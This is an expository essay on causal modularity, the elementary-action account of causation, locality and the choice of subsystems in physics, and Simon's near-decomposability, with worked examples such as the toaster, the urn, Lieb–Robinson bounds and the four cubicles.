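Cartwright (2001), in *Modularity*, argues that many causal systems are not modular. The version of modularity Cartwright attacks requires each effect to have a cause of its own that affects nothing else in the system. In one kind of toaster, a moving lever pushes the rack open and also breaks the electrical circuit. The rack is bolted to the lever, so no separate cause moves only the rack. Cartwright also describes a bomb that can't be defused and a device sealed in a vacuum so that reaching one part disturbs all the others. If modularity were universal, we would have to say that such devices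 are impossible, or that what happens inside them isn't causation.

Hausman argues in defense that the causes we usually name are incomplete. A complete cause includes helping conditions and the absence of disturbances, and two effects of the same lever will differ in some of these. The bolt, for instance, helps to move the rack but not to break the circuit. Cartwright answers that the bolt is part of what makes the toaster's causal laws hold, not one of the causes at work in it. Disturbances don't help Hausman's case either, because they tend to destroy the relation between cause and effect, whereas the theory requires them to add an adjustable amount to the effect.

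Hausman and Cartwright seem to have different actions in mind. Someone using an intact toaster can't move the rack without the lever. Someone repairing it can undo the bolt and move the rack by hand, which replaces the rack's mechanism and leaves the circuit's mechanism unchanged. Cartwright explicitly sets aside this second kind of modularity, in which one law could be replaced while the others stay the same, and says only that there are no grounds for assuming the right replacements always exist. Since the causal factorization relies on replaceable mechanisms, the toaster is not a counterexample to it. But the example does show that whether a system is modular can depend on whether someone is repairing it or using it.

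Another argument for modularity is that we need it to test causal claims. Cartwright replies with the placebo effect. A pill delivers medicine, but being given it also makes patients feel cared for, which may help them recover. Doctors separate the two effects by giving other patients an inert pill and subtracting their recovery rate, not by finding a way to deliver the medicine without the psychological effect. If 60% recover with the medicine and 40% with the inert pill, the medicine accounts for 20 percentage points, although no single action changed only the medicine. A defender of modularity could reply that replacing the inert pill with the real one does change only the medicine. That is a good answer for drug trials, but it depends on being able to make a convincing fake.

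The causal-inference researcher Judea Pearl has argued that without modularity, claims about what would have happened are ambiguous. If one cause fully determines two effects, it is unclear what we should keep fixed when we suppose that the first effect had been different. Pearl's theory removes the ambiguity by changing only the first effect's mechanism. Cartwright objects that any theory with definite answers would also remove it, including one that changes the common cause and lets both effects follow. Pearl's argument shows that modularity is convenient for his theory, but not that all causal systems have it.

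None of this has produced an agreed definition of causation. Kistler (2025), in *Metaphysics of Causation*, surveys the main accounts, including those based on interventions, and concludes that none provides a complete reductive analysis.

### Starting from the actions

Janzing and Garrido Mejia avoid the circularity by reversing the order of definition. They start with *elementary actions* and define the causal structure as whatever lets each action change at most one mechanism.

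They give two versions for a pair of variables. In the statistical version, X causes Y if there are only two kinds of elementary action:

- actions that change P(X) and preserve P(Y | X)
- actions that preserve P(X) and change P(Y | X)

The unit-level version applies to a single case, such as one roll of a ball. X causes Y if each elementary action either changes x while y keeps following the same rule, y = m(x), or leaves x unchanged. In the statistical version for more than two variables, a graph counts as causal if every elementary action changes at most one of the factors p(x_i | pa_i).

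In one of their examples, a child places a ball somewhere on a sloping track, and two light barriers measure its speed at the bottom. X is the starting position and Y is the speed. An older child will tend to start the ball higher up, which changes P(X) but not P(Y | X). Moving the light barriers further along the track, where the ball has slowed down, changes P(Y | X) but not P(X). Changing P(Y) while preserving P(X | Y) would require changing both the child's behavior and the barriers, with the two changes matched exactly. The starting position is the cause because the easy actions change a single factor only when the joint distribution is factored into P(X) and P(Y | X).

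The two directions don't usually tie because, as the rain example showed, changing one causal factor normally changes both reverse factors. A proposition gives exact conditions for this when only p(x) changes. X and Y must have the same finite number of values, every combination of values must have positive probability, and the table of joint probabilities p(x, y) must have full rank, meaning that no row is a weighted sum of the others.

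To see why p(x | y) must change, write p′ for the new probabilities and suppose it had stayed the same. Bayes' rule would then give

p′(x) p(y) = p(x) p′(y)

for every x and y. Summing over y gives p′(x) = p(x), which contradicts the assumption that p(x) changed.

Without the rank assumption, p(y) might not change when the distribution of the cause does. Suppose patients on a low dose get worse, stay the same or improve with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. On a high dose the probabilities are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and on a medium dose they are exactly halfway between, at 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. If doctors start with equal numbers on each dose and then switch to 40% low, 20% medium and 40% high, the overall outcome probabilities don't change. If we treated the outcome as the cause, this would look like a change to the mechanism for the dose alone, so the data from this one action would fit both causal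 directions.

The assumption of positive probabilities matters too. If the track had no friction and the barriers measured without error, each starting position would produce exactly one speed. Replacing the child would then change P(X) and P(Y) but preserve both conditional distributions, so the change would be consistent with either causal direction. Only moving the barriers would distinguish the two. This is also why the unit-level version relies on actions that change the effect alone.

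### An urn in which blue causes red

Unlike the ball track, the next example has no obvious causal direction before anyone lists the actions. An urn contains blue and red balls, and a player has four moves. The last column gives the total number of balls, which Janzing and Garrido Mejia do not use as a variable.

| Move | Blue | Red | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a red ball with a blue one | +1 | −1 | 0 |
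| Replace a blue ball with a red one | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Add a red ball | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Remove a red ball | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The replacements change the number of blue balls and preserve the rule "red = total − blue". Adding or removing a red ball changes the rule, because it changes the total, but not the number of blue balls. By the unit-level definition, the number of blue balls causes the number of red balls. Changing only the number of blue balls takes at least two moves, such as adding a red ball and then replacing it with a blue one.

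This result is odd because, if the balls are molecules and red ones turn into blue ones, it means the amount of product causes the amount of raw material. The replacements also treat the colors symmetrically. They count as interventions on blue only because the other two moves add and remove red balls. If those moves added and removed blue balls instead, red would cause blue.

Even with a fixed set of actions, whether the urn contains any causal relation depends on which quantities we count. If we describe the urn by the number of blue balls and the total number of balls, each move changes exactly one of the two, as the table shows, and no arrow connects them. A learner that prefers sparse interactions would choose this description.

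With more colors, the mismatch between actions and arrows grows. Janzing and Garrido Mejia number the colors from 1 to n. Players can exchange a ball for one of a neighboring color, and they can add or remove balls of color 1. No move changes more than two counts, but the resulting graph has an arrow between every pair of counts, so 100 colors give 4,950 arrows. In another version, balls come in packages, and package j contains one ball of each color from 1 to j. Adding the largest package changes all 100 counts, but the graph is a chain with only 99 arrows. Actions that change few variables can therefore produce a denser graph than actions that change many.

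Janzing and Garrido Mejia are uneasy about the first version. If players add and remove balls of type 100 instead of type 1, every arrow in the graph reverses, including those between types in the middle, whose exchanges have not changed. They admit that this contradicts the spirit of modularity, the idea that each mechanism is a separate part of nature, but they think causal directions between abstract quantities may really depend on such distant details.

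What counts as a change to one mechanism still depends partly on the world, as their example of a rabbit hutch shows. Suppose that each of ten rabbits eats 100 grams a day and there is plenty of food. Adding a rabbit raises total consumption but not consumption per rabbit, while giving the rabbits an appetizer raises both, so consumption per rabbit causes the total. If there are only 500 grams to share, adding a rabbit lowers consumption per rabbit but doesn't change the total, while providing more food raises both, so the total causes consumption per rabbit. The variables are the same in both cases, but the food supply determines which of them adding a rabbit changes.

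### What the definition leaves open

On this account, mechanism independence is true by definition. If the elementary actions changed two mechanisms at once, we would have the wrong causal graph. The 2024 journal version, *A phenomenological account for causality in terms of elementary actions*, describes causal relations as defined by the interface between a system and an outside agent, rather than as internal to the system.

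The definition still has content, because for some sets of actions no graph assigns each action to a single mechanism. It also doesn't guarantee that mechanism shifts between environments are sparse, since each elementary action changes one mechanism but two countries may differ by thousands of such actions.

Janzing and Garrido Mejia give two reasons to take the resulting graphs seriously. If independent random events trigger the different kinds of action, the data satisfy the causal Markov condition, and the graph can be joined consistently to a larger one that includes whatever controls the actions. They also prove that an action changing one factor still changes at most one after we drop some variables, provided we don't drop a common cause of those we keep.

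Some variables can't change one at a time under any action. The hours that a person spends on work, exercise, sleep and everything else must add up to 24, so nobody can work an hour more without doing an hour less of something else. This makes the meaning of "the effect of work on health" unclear, since an hour taken from sleep may do more harm than an hour taken from television. If someone worked less in order to exercise more, we could go by their intention and say they intervened on exercise, but people often don't know why they do things.

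Elementary actions give a partial answer. If the person always takes time from the "everything else" category, then work, exercise and sleep can each vary separately, and "everything else" is their effect. If the person always takes time from sleep, sleep is the effect. Either way, one variable has a mechanism that no action can change, because no action makes the day longer.

This is awkward for the definition, which *What is causal about causal models and representations?* reads as requiring at least one action for every variable, a requirement it considers too strict. A model of a treatment, an outcome and a common cause of both can be useful to a doctor who can change only the treatment, because the other two mechanisms stay the same.

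If X has always been 0 and an action sets it to 1, the earlier data don't show how Y behaves when X is 1, so we can't tell whether P(Y | X) changed. The journal version removes this formal problem by assuming that each mechanism is defined even for values that never occur, but the model then contains claims that go beyond the observed data.

Papineau (2025), in *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation*, explains the success of causal inference by laws that build on one another and whose outside influences are independent, rather than starting from actions. This locates causal direction in the world, and it often gives the same answer as starting from actions. In the urn, if separate coin flips decide on the replacements and on the additions and removals, an algorithm that looks for independent influences will also find that blue causes red. After very many moves, though, the counts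 become nearly bell-shaped, and independent influences fit both directions almost equally well, while the list of moves still favors blue as the cause.

The hardest question is why only some actions are elementary. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* considers a rule that counts only the simplest way of carrying out an intervention. Under this rule, if we want to know what smoking does to the heart, we should exclude people who took up smoking and started exercising to compensate, since taking up smoking alone is simpler. But the rule requires a measure of simplicity, and whether a model is right can depend on which measure we use.

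In the paper's example, a person can walk to one of six places, three on the left and three on the right. Two of the places on the left give a reward and one gives a penalty. A model that only distinguishes left from right predicts that going left gives a reward two thirds of the time. This is correct if the simplest way to go left is to pick one of the three places at random. If the simplest way is to take the fewest steps, the person always ends up at the nearest place, which gives the penalty, and the prediction is wrong.

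In *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I*, Thomas (2025) accepts that observational data can't tell us which concrete manipulation an intervention in a model stands for, and treats the choice as a conjecture. On this view, two learners with the same data could start from different conjectures. Janzing and Garrido Mejia hope physics can offer more objective help, since researchers there already study how many basic operations it takes to cool a molecule or measure a quantum system. They leave open where the notion of a basic operation comes from.

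They also accept that some systems need no such definition. In a machine whose variables describe separate parts, inspecting the hardware can settle what an action intervenes on. The journal version advises choosing variables that represent distant parts, because touching one part is clearly not an intervention on the others. The parts can interact only through signals that travel between them, which the arrows in the causal graph can represent. Where this method applies, an action changes only one mechanism because of where the parts are in space. The method doesn't apply to quantities without separate locations, such as Spirtes's example of inflation and gross domestic product.

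## Evidence from physics: locality and the choice of subsystems

The advice to choose variables that represent distant parts relies on *locality*, the property that parts of a system interact directly only with their neighbors, or only in small groups. Locality is probably the best reason from physics to think that sparse interactions belong to the world.

### How few interactions the laws of physics need

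In *Why is AI hard and Physics simple?*, Roberts (2021) counts the interactions that a theory of N parts could contain. A part is anything that can vary on its own, such as the direction of a tiny magnet at one point in a crystal. If every group of parts can have its own interaction, there are about 2^N possible interactions. If at most k parts can interact at once, there are about N^k/k!. If the parts sit on a d-dimensional grid and interact only with their nearest neighbors, there are about Nd, because each part has 2d neighbors and each link joins two parts.

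| Which parts can interact | Formula | 100 parts | 1,000 parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any group | 2^N | about 10^30 | about 10^301 |
| At most four at once | N^4/24 | 4.2 million | 42 billion |
| At most two at once | N^2/2 | 5,000 | 500,000 |
| Neighbors on a three-dimensional grid | 3N | 300 | 3,000 |

Physicists have to measure the strength of each interaction. Roberts points out that measuring 2^N strengths would take about as many experiments as anyone could ever perform on the system, so the theory would have nothing left to predict. Successful theories need far fewer measurements. They usually also assume *translation invariance*, meaning that the laws are the same everywhere. Physicists who measure an electron's charge on Earth don't need to measure it again on the Moon, so the number of strengths to measure stops growing with N.

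Translation invariance fits badly, though, with the half of the independent-mechanisms principle that says mechanisms carry no information about each other. If the same rule holds at every point on a grid, we can infer every mechanism from any one of them, as with the two thermostats from the same factory. Janzing and Schölkopf could treat the shared law as background knowledge and ask only whether what remains is independent. Locality doesn't guarantee sparse shifts either, since warming a crystal changes the behavior of every magnet in it.

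Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2017), in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, make a similar argument about the *Hamiltonian*, the formula for a system's energy, which also determines how the system changes over time. In physics, the Hamiltonian is usually a polynomial of degree two to four. A term can connect at most as many variables as its degree, so no term in such a polynomial connects more than four. The degree is low partly because low-degree polynomials approximate almost any smooth formula when disturbances are small, and partly because higher-degree terms tend to matter little to someone who observes only large-scale quantities.

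Lin and colleagues extend the idea to data by treating the negative logarithm of a probability distribution as a Hamiltonian. For a recording of 1,000 successive air pressures, a Hamiltonian that is a general polynomial of degree two has about half a million coefficients. If only neighboring moments interact, a few thousand remain, and if the rule is also the same at every moment, only three do. Lin and colleagues think such reductions help explain why neural networks of practical size can learn to recognize images.

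Batterman and Woodward (2025) agree in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* that networks succeed partly because of how the world is structured, but they doubt that low polynomial degree is the structure that matters for images. They argue that a network probably has to use *higher-order correlations* to tell cats from dogs. These are patterns among three or more pixels that don't follow from those among pairs. With a colleague, they converted handwritten digits to black and white and calculated how often two or three pixels at given spacings were all white. The triples distinguished the digits clearly better than the pairs.

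This result doesn't contradict the claim about physical laws, because even in a magnet whose atoms interact only in pairs, influences pass from one pair to the next and can create higher-order correlations among larger groups of atoms. But it suggests that sparse laws for atoms need not produce simple rules for pixels. Batterman and Woodward trace many regularities in photographs to objects, which have fairly uniform brightness and partly hide one another. Those regularities don't follow in any obvious way from the degree of a Hamiltonian.

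### A limit on how fast influence spreads

Locality also limits how soon an action in one place can affect another. In relativity, the limit is the speed of light, so nothing done on the Moon can affect an experiment on Earth for about 1.3 seconds. Grids of quantum parts have a speed limit of their own, even if nobody includes relativity in the equations. Elliott Lieb and Derek Robinson proved this in 1972 for parts with short-range interactions of limited strength. A common form of the *Lieb–Robinson bound* is:

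‖[A(t), B]‖ ≤ C e^(−(L − vt)/ξ)

The left side measures how much a disturbance B can change a measurement A a distance L away after a time t. The speed v, the length ξ and the constant C depend on the grid and the interactions, but not on the size of the whole system. Suppose v is 10 grid steps per second, ξ is 2 steps and C is 1. Five seconds after a disturbance, its effect 100 steps away is at most e^(−25), or about one part in 70 billion. After ten seconds, the bound no longer rules anything out.

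So the number of direct causes a variable has depends on how often we observe the system. On a line of parts with this speed limit, the state of one part can depend noticeably on about 21 parts one second earlier, and on about 201 parts ten seconds earlier. The physical process is the same, but a model with the longer time step may need almost ten times as many arrows.

### Whether locality presupposes a division into parts

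We have to decide what the parts of a system are before we can count the interactions between them. Cotler, Penington and Ranard (2017), in *Locality from the Spectrum*, mention four particles that move along a line and interact only when they touch. We can describe the same motion with two dots on a plane. The positions of the first two particles become one dot's horizontal and vertical coordinates, and the positions of the other two become the second dot's. The first and third particles touch whenever the dots have the same horizontal coordinate, even if the dots are far apart vertically, so the interaction is local for the particles but not for the dots.

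Quantum mechanics allows many more redescriptions of this kind. The simplest quantum part is a *qubit*, which has two basic states. Ten qubits together have 2^10 = 1,024 basic states, so their Hamiltonian is a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix. The matrix alone doesn't specify how the system divides into qubits. A *tensor product structure* supplies that division by specifying which measurements belong to which part.

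Choosing different basic states changes the entries of the matrix, just as switching from positions to normal modes changed the stiffness matrix of the two weights on springs. But the *spectrum*, the list of energies the system can have, stays the same.

A system's energy spectrum contains some information about its parts. If a system consists of two qubits that don't interact, each of its energies is the sum of one energy from each qubit. The energies 0, 1, 3 and 4 fit this pattern, since each is 0 or 1 plus 0 or 3, but 0, 1, 3 and 5 don't, so a system with those energies can't be divided into two qubits that don't interact. *Quantum mereology and subsystems from the spectrum* (Loizeau and Sels, 2024) uses this fact to search for weakly interacting halves of a system without knowing its parts in advance.

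But the same spectrum can fit very different patterns of interaction. Suppose the energy of three coins is 1 if the number of heads is even and −1 if it is odd. All three coins interact, because the effect of turning one over depends on the other two. If we describe the same system using the first two coins and a third variable for whether the total number of heads is even, the energy depends only on that third variable, so nothing interacts. *Unveiling Order from Chaos by approximate 2-localization of random matrices* (Loizeau, Morone and Sels, 2023) gives a quantum version of this example.

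### When the energies determine the interactions

Cotler and colleagues ask how often a Hamiltonian has a local description, and how often it has more than one. A description is local in their weaker sense if each interaction involves only a few parts, and in their stronger sense if each part also interacts with only a few others, such as its neighbors on a grid.

A random Hamiltonian almost never has a local description. Twenty qubits have about a million energies, which can all vary independently. A Hamiltonian with only single-qubit and pairwise terms has 1,771 adjustable numbers, so the spectra it can produce form a set of much lower dimension. A random spectrum has zero probability of falling in that set, just as a random point in a room has zero probability of lying exactly on a given line.

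Cotler and colleagues argue that a Hamiltonian that has a local description usually has only one. They call any further local description a *dual*. They prove that if a single Hamiltonian of a given kind and size has no duals and meets some technical conditions, then almost all Hamiltonians of that kind and size have none. Because this result is conditional, it doesn't prove outright that duals are rare.

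Cotler and colleagues construct a polynomial in the entries of the Hamiltonian that equals zero exactly when the Hamiltonian has duals arbitrarily close to it. A polynomial that is nonzero at one point is nonzero almost everywhere, so a single example with a nonzero value is enough to show that almost all Hamiltonians of that kind have no nearby duals. A second theorem uses algebraic geometry to show that almost all of them have the same total number of duals, near or far. One Hamiltonian with no duals would therefore show that almost all have none, but such an example still has to be found.

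Cotler and colleagues looked for duals by computer, using chains of six qubits in which only neighbors interact and the same rule holds along the whole chain. They generated 1,000 random Hamiltonians and, for each one, searched from another random starting point for a Hamiltonian with the same energies. Every search led back to the original or to a trivially relabeled version of it. This is good evidence that these Hamiltonians have no duals, but not a proof, because a search can miss solutions. It also covers only small systems and duals of the same restricted kind. Cotler and colleagues conjecture that the result extends to larger systems.

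The one-dimensional Ising model is an exception. It is a row of tiny magnets, or spins, in which neighbors interact with strength J and a sideways field of strength h acts on each spin. We can describe the same row with new spins, each of which represents whether two neighboring old spins agree. In the new description, neighbors interact with strength h and the field has strength J. Apart from corrections at the ends of the row, the two descriptions have the same form and are equally local. Yet some measurements on a single new spin involve a long stretch of the old ones.

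An outside action can break the tie between the two descriptions. Changing the sideways field on one old spin changes only one number in either description. But applying an upright field to the first spin in a row of 100 adds a term that involves one spin in the old description and all 100 in the new one, because working out which way the first spin points then requires the whole chain of agreements and the direction of the last spin. Anyone who can apply upright fields to single spins therefore has a reason to prefer the old description, but that reason doesn't come from the original Hamiltonian.

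### One division or infinitely many

Stoica (2024), in *Does the Hamiltonian determine the tensor product structure and the 3d space?*, proves the seemingly opposite result that no method can pick out a unique division into parts from the energies alone. The proof relies on symmetries, transformations that leave the Hamiltonian unchanged. Applying a symmetry to one division gives a division that the Hamiltonian fits equally well, so the first can be unique only if every symmetry leaves it unchanged too.

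Counting dimensions shows that the Hamiltonian alone cannot fix the division into subsystems. For n qubits, the transformations that preserve a given division have 3n + 1 adjustable numbers, nearly all of which describe rotations of single qubits. The Hamiltonian's symmetries have at least 2^n, one for each energy. With ten qubits, that is 31 against at least 1,024, so fixing the division takes at least 993 further numbers. *Why the Hamilton operator alone is not enough* (2009) had already given an example of a Hamiltonian with a continuous family of comparably good divisions.

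Both results can be true because they use different standards for when two divisions count as the same. Cotler and colleagues treat two divisions as equivalent if the Hamiltonian has the same form in both, with the same interactions at the same strengths, while Stoica treats them as different if they assign different measurements to the parts. Similarly, an instruction to place six chairs evenly around a circular table determines where the chairs stand relative to one another, but not where the first one goes. Stoica's *Comment on "On the emergence of preferred structures in quantum theory"* (2026) draws a similar distinction, describing the earlier result as uniqueness of the Hamiltonian's form.

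Stoica also argues that the looser standard ignores a physical difference between divisions. Two parts are *entangled* if separate descriptions of each can't capture their joint state. Whether they are entangled depends on how we divide the system. The passage of time is a symmetry of the Hamiltonian, so moving a division forward by an hour gives one that is equivalent by the looser standard. The same state may be entangled under one of these divisions and not under the other. Stoica concludes that if they were really the same division, entanglement could never change over time, but it does.

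A defender of the looser standard can reply that it compares laws, not states. Once someone specifies the state relative to one of the equivalent divisions, its entanglement can change in the ordinary way. This seems right, but the defender is then conceding that the Hamiltonian doesn't determine which measurements belong to which part. Two learners could agree that the world is a row of 100 parts with certain interactions between neighbors and still disagree about what the parts are. That would be a serious problem for the claim that abstractions converge.

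Cotler and colleagues suggest that the existence of observers may explain why we favor local divisions. If interactions were non-local, an observer who started in one small group of parts would soon be spread across the whole system, so lasting observers may need local interactions. Roberts similarly connects the sparse laws we find to the fact that we are local and can perform only local experiments. These arguments give a reason to prefer local divisions to non-local ones, but not to prefer one of Stoica's divisions to another, because the Hamiltonian is equally local in all of them.

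### Descriptions that are almost local

Measurements are never exact, so it also matters whether a random Hamiltonian comes close to having a local description. Cotler and colleagues left this question open, though they thought their dimension count might indicate that the answer is no.

Loizeau, Morone and Sels tested whether Hamiltonians with only single-qubit and pairwise terms can reproduce the energies of random matrices. For each system size, they generated 200 matrices and adjusted the strengths of these terms to match the energies as closely as possible. Up to six qubits, they matched every spectrum to machine precision. Between seven and 14 qubits, the average squared error shrank exponentially as the system grew. At 14 qubits, there are 16,384 energies to match, while a pairwise Hamiltonian with real entries has only 483 adjustable strengths.

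Part of the explanation is probably that large random matrices have very similar spectra. Their energies tend not to cluster, so the spacing is fairly regular, and a close fit to one spectrum nearly fits another. More unusual spectra can be harder to match. For example, a 20-qubit Hamiltonian might give one energy to a small group of states and another to all the rest. Loizeau and colleagues derive a bound which implies that no pairwise Hamiltonian has exactly this spectrum unless the group contains at least 593 of the roughly one million states.

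Exact pairwise descriptions are therefore as rare as Cotler and colleagues found, but approximate ones seem to be common, so a physicist who fits a system's energies with a pairwise model to within measurement error learns little about whether the system is special. Similarly, finding non-interacting modes in a single setting revealed little about a particular arrangement of weights on springs, because every arrangement had them.

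Uniqueness also looks less secure for approximate descriptions. Loizeau and colleagues expect most combinations of the interaction strengths to have little effect on the energies. They welcome this because a pairwise description then doesn't require fine-tuning. But it also means many different sets of strengths fit almost equally well, so two learners with imprecise data could settle on different ones.

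But pairwise interaction is a much weaker condition than locality in space. In these models, any qubit can interact with any other, so the qubits have no neighbors and no distances between them. Roberts considers such a condition far too weak to single out theories that resemble our universe. Loizeau and Sels report that dropping some of the interactions can produce a kind of spatial arrangement, but this is far from showing that random spectra usually fit a three-dimensional grid. Spatial locality is therefore better evidence than pairwise interaction that sparsity belongs to the world.

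### From particles and fields to everyday variables

People seldom reason about particles and fields, and locality is easy to lose when we leave variables out. An electric charge acts directly only on the electromagnetic field around it, and the field carries the influence elsewhere. If we drop the field from the variables, every charge acts directly on every other, so 30 charges have 435 pairwise interactions. Lin and colleagues warn that even if a very simple Hamiltonian generates a dataset, discarding some of the variables or replacing them with arbitrary functions of them generally makes the resulting distribution complicated. Averaging over neighbors, however, sometimes preserves locality.

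Everyday variables leave out nearly all physical detail. An economist's model of a city might include the price of bread at each bakery but not the phone calls and websites through which bakers learn of one another's prices. These influences travel locally, through wires and air, but in the model any bakery's price may directly affect any other's. If prices are recorded once a day, the limit on signal speed doesn't rule out any of these direct effects, because light could travel halfway around the Earth in about 0.07 seconds.

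Locality is more useful for objects such as cups and chairs, which mostly affect one another by touching. Pushing one cup off a table doesn't affect the cups in the next room. But this also depends on the particles in each cup holding together strongly and interacting only weakly with those in other cups. Locality allows matter to be arranged this way but doesn't require it. The water in a glass obeys the same local laws as furniture, yet it doesn't divide into lasting objects that somebody could move one at a time.

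## Evidence from modular systems: near-decomposability in theory and in measured networks

The economist Herbert Simon thought that a large share of complex systems, from molecules to governments, are *nearly decomposable*, meaning that interactions are strong within their parts and weak between them. In *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, Ando and Simon (1961) worked out how such systems behave over time, and in 1962 Simon gave a reason to expect them.

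### Four cubicles in two rooms

Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, illustrates the theorem with a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between rooms insulate well but not perfectly, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Take two rooms with two cubicles each. Suppose that each degree of difference between two cubicles in the same room changes their temperatures by 1 degree per hour, and that each degree of difference between any two cubicles in different rooms changes them by 0.01. If x_1 and x_2 are the temperatures in the first room and x_3 and x_4 those in the second, then:

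change in x_1 per hour = (x_2 − x_1) + 0.01 (x_3 − x_1) + 0.01 (x_4 − x_1)

The other three temperatures follow the same pattern. Subtracting the rule for x_2 from the rule for x_1 shows that the difference between the two cubicles shrinks at a rate of 2.02. The partition contributes 2, because one cubicle cools while the other warms, and the links to the other room contribute 0.02. If A and B are the average temperatures of the two rooms, adding the rules instead gives:

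change in A per hour = 0.02 (B − A)

change in B per hour = 0.02 (A − B)

The difference between the rooms therefore shrinks at a rate of 0.04, about fifty times more slowly than the differences inside them.

| Hours | x_1 | x_2 | x_3 | x_4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0 | 10.0 | 14.0 | 6.0 |
| 3 | 19.5 | 19.4 | 10.6 | 10.6 |
| 25 | 16.8 | 16.8 | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| 100 | 15.1 | 15.1 | 14.9 | 14.9 |

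After three hours, one thermometer per room is enough to predict everything that follows. Ando and Simon proved a general version of this result for linear systems. In the short run, each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others, and in the long run, subsystems affect one another only through one summary variable each. Greater accuracy requires weaker links between subsystems, but if we tolerate any error at all, the links can have some strength above zero. *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems* (Courtois, 1975) relates the size of the error to the strongest link between subsystems and to how strongly the parts within each subsystem are connected.

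The rule for the averages is exact here only because every cubicle has the same link to both cubicles in the other room. Suppose instead that heat passes between the rooms only through a wall shared by the second and third cubicles, at a rate of 0.04. The first room is ten degrees warmer on average, but it gains heat from the second room for about ten minutes because the second cubicle starts at 10 degrees and the third at 14. The averages predict the heat flow between the rooms well only once the temperatures inside each room have evened out.

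This matters for whether different learners find the same variables. A learner that recorded four scrambled mixtures of the temperatures would still find the rates 2.02 and 0.04, because a linear change of variables doesn't alter them. It would also find that only two independent quantities survive the first few hours. Averaging over the wrong groups of cubicles doesn't preserve both quantities. The average of the first and third cubicles starts at 22 degrees and that of the second and fourth at 8, but within three hours both are about 15, and neither helps predict which room will be warmer.

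The two surviving quantities still don't have to be A and B. As with the two weights on springs, the average and the difference of A and B carry the same information and don't interact at all. The theorem identifies what information will last, but learners can choose which variables to express it in.

The interactions are also not sparse if we simply count them. Every cubicle directly affects every other, so each of the four temperatures has the other three among its direct causes. If we ignore links weaker than 0.1, only one of those three remains. We can safely ignore the weak links over the first hour but not over the first week, because they eventually bring the rooms to the same temperature.

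### The two watchmakers

Simon explains why such systems should be common with a story about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Customers keep phoning, and an unfinished assembly falls apart whenever its maker puts it down to answer. Tempus builds each watch in one go. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch, which takes 111 small assemblies. When the phone rings, Hora loses the work on a few parts at most, but Tempus can lose almost a whole watch.

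With a 1% chance of interruption for each part added, Tempus finishes about one watch in every 23,000 attempts. Simon estimates that Tempus needs about 4,000 times as long per watch as Hora. The exact figure is closer to 2,000, because Simon counts five parts' work for each of Hora's attempts, but nine in ten attempts succeed and use all ten parts. Hora's advantage depends on how often the phone interrupts the work. At one interruption per thousand parts, Tempus takes only about one and a half times as long, and with no interruptions Tempus is slightly faster.

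In evolution, the interruptions are whatever scatters parts before they form something stable. Complex forms appear much sooner if they can be built from simpler forms that last on their own, so hierarchies are the complex forms that have had time to evolve. Simon doesn't take the numbers literally, but he extends the idea even to empires, noting that Alexander's broke up into some of the major units that had composed it.

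The watchmaker story applies only to things that came together step by step. The atmosphere did not form by combining smaller stable units, so the argument gives no reason to expect the weather to be nearly decomposable. The story also explains only how a system's parts came together, not how they interact afterwards. Hora can put down a finished unit without it falling apart, but once the watch is running, one jammed wheel can stop all the others.

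Simon also argues, without relying on a system's history, that the capacity for strong interactions often runs out. An oxygen atom can form two bonds. When two oxygen atoms join, each uses up both of its bonds, and the molecule has only weak attractions left for its neighbors. Electrical forces are much stronger than gravity, but positive and negative charges mostly cancel within small bodies, so gravity dominates between planets. People can hold only one conversation at a time, which limits how many others they can deal with closely.

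This seems to be better evidence that near-decomposability belongs to the world, because it follows from how the interactions work. It has exceptions too, such as diamond. Carbon atoms can bond to more carbon atoms indefinitely, and a diamond has no intermediate units between the atom and the whole crystal.

### Whether we would notice the exceptions

Simon also raised a doubt about this evidence. Complex systems that are not nearly decomposable might largely escape our observation and understanding, because analyzing them would take more memory and calculation than we can manage. The systems we understand would then be nearly decomposable even if most systems were not. Simon did not try to settle whether the pattern comes from these limits or from the world's own structure, but he thought the watchmaker argument gave reason to believe that the world's structure was at least half of the explanation.

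Simon also remarks that how complex a structure is depends critically on how we describe it. He gives the example of a grid of 64 letters that takes only 35 symbols to write down once its repeated blocks have names. But this description is shorter only because the grid has repeated blocks. Simon's "empty world hypothesis", that "most things are only weakly connected with most other things", similarly lets us describe the world briefly by leaving out the weak connections, but whether we can do so without losing much accuracy depends on the world.

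Some strong connections cut across the hierarchy. Simon mentions that household consumption is strongly linked to most of the economy. *Complex systems* (2011), a blog post on Simon's paper, adds the examples of labor unions and business lobbies. A lobby group may influence both a government's policies and a healthcare system's strategy without being part of either.

In an introduction to a reprint of Simon's paper, the philosopher Paul Cilliers calls the hope that such connections are unimportant "a little optimistic". They are nonlinear, so their effects are hard to predict in any general way, and he suggests thinking of complex systems as both decomposable and non-decomposable. Suppose the building has a fire alarm that turns on the sprinklers in every room when any cubicle reaches 60 degrees. On an ordinary day this connection has no effect, so no measurement of heat flow would reveal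 it, but during a fire it is the strongest connection in the building.

Results similar to the theorem's can also hold in nonlinear systems. Fisher (1963), in *Decomposability, Near Decomposability, and Balanced Price Change under Constant Returns to Scale*, obtained such results for the long-run behavior of a nonlinear model of prices. But they cover only one class of smooth economic models, which doesn't include the fire alarm.

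### How modules evolve in simulations

Simulations suggest that stable building blocks are not enough to make evolving systems modular. Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2007), in *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks*, note that simulated evolution toward a constant goal usually produces non-modular networks. Even a network that starts out modular soon gains connections that improve its performance and make its modules less distinct.

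Researchers usually measure modularity with a score called Q, which is the share of a network's links that fall within groups minus the share expected by chance. They divide the network into the groups that give the highest Q. If 90% of links fall within groups and chance would put 50% there, Q is 0.4.

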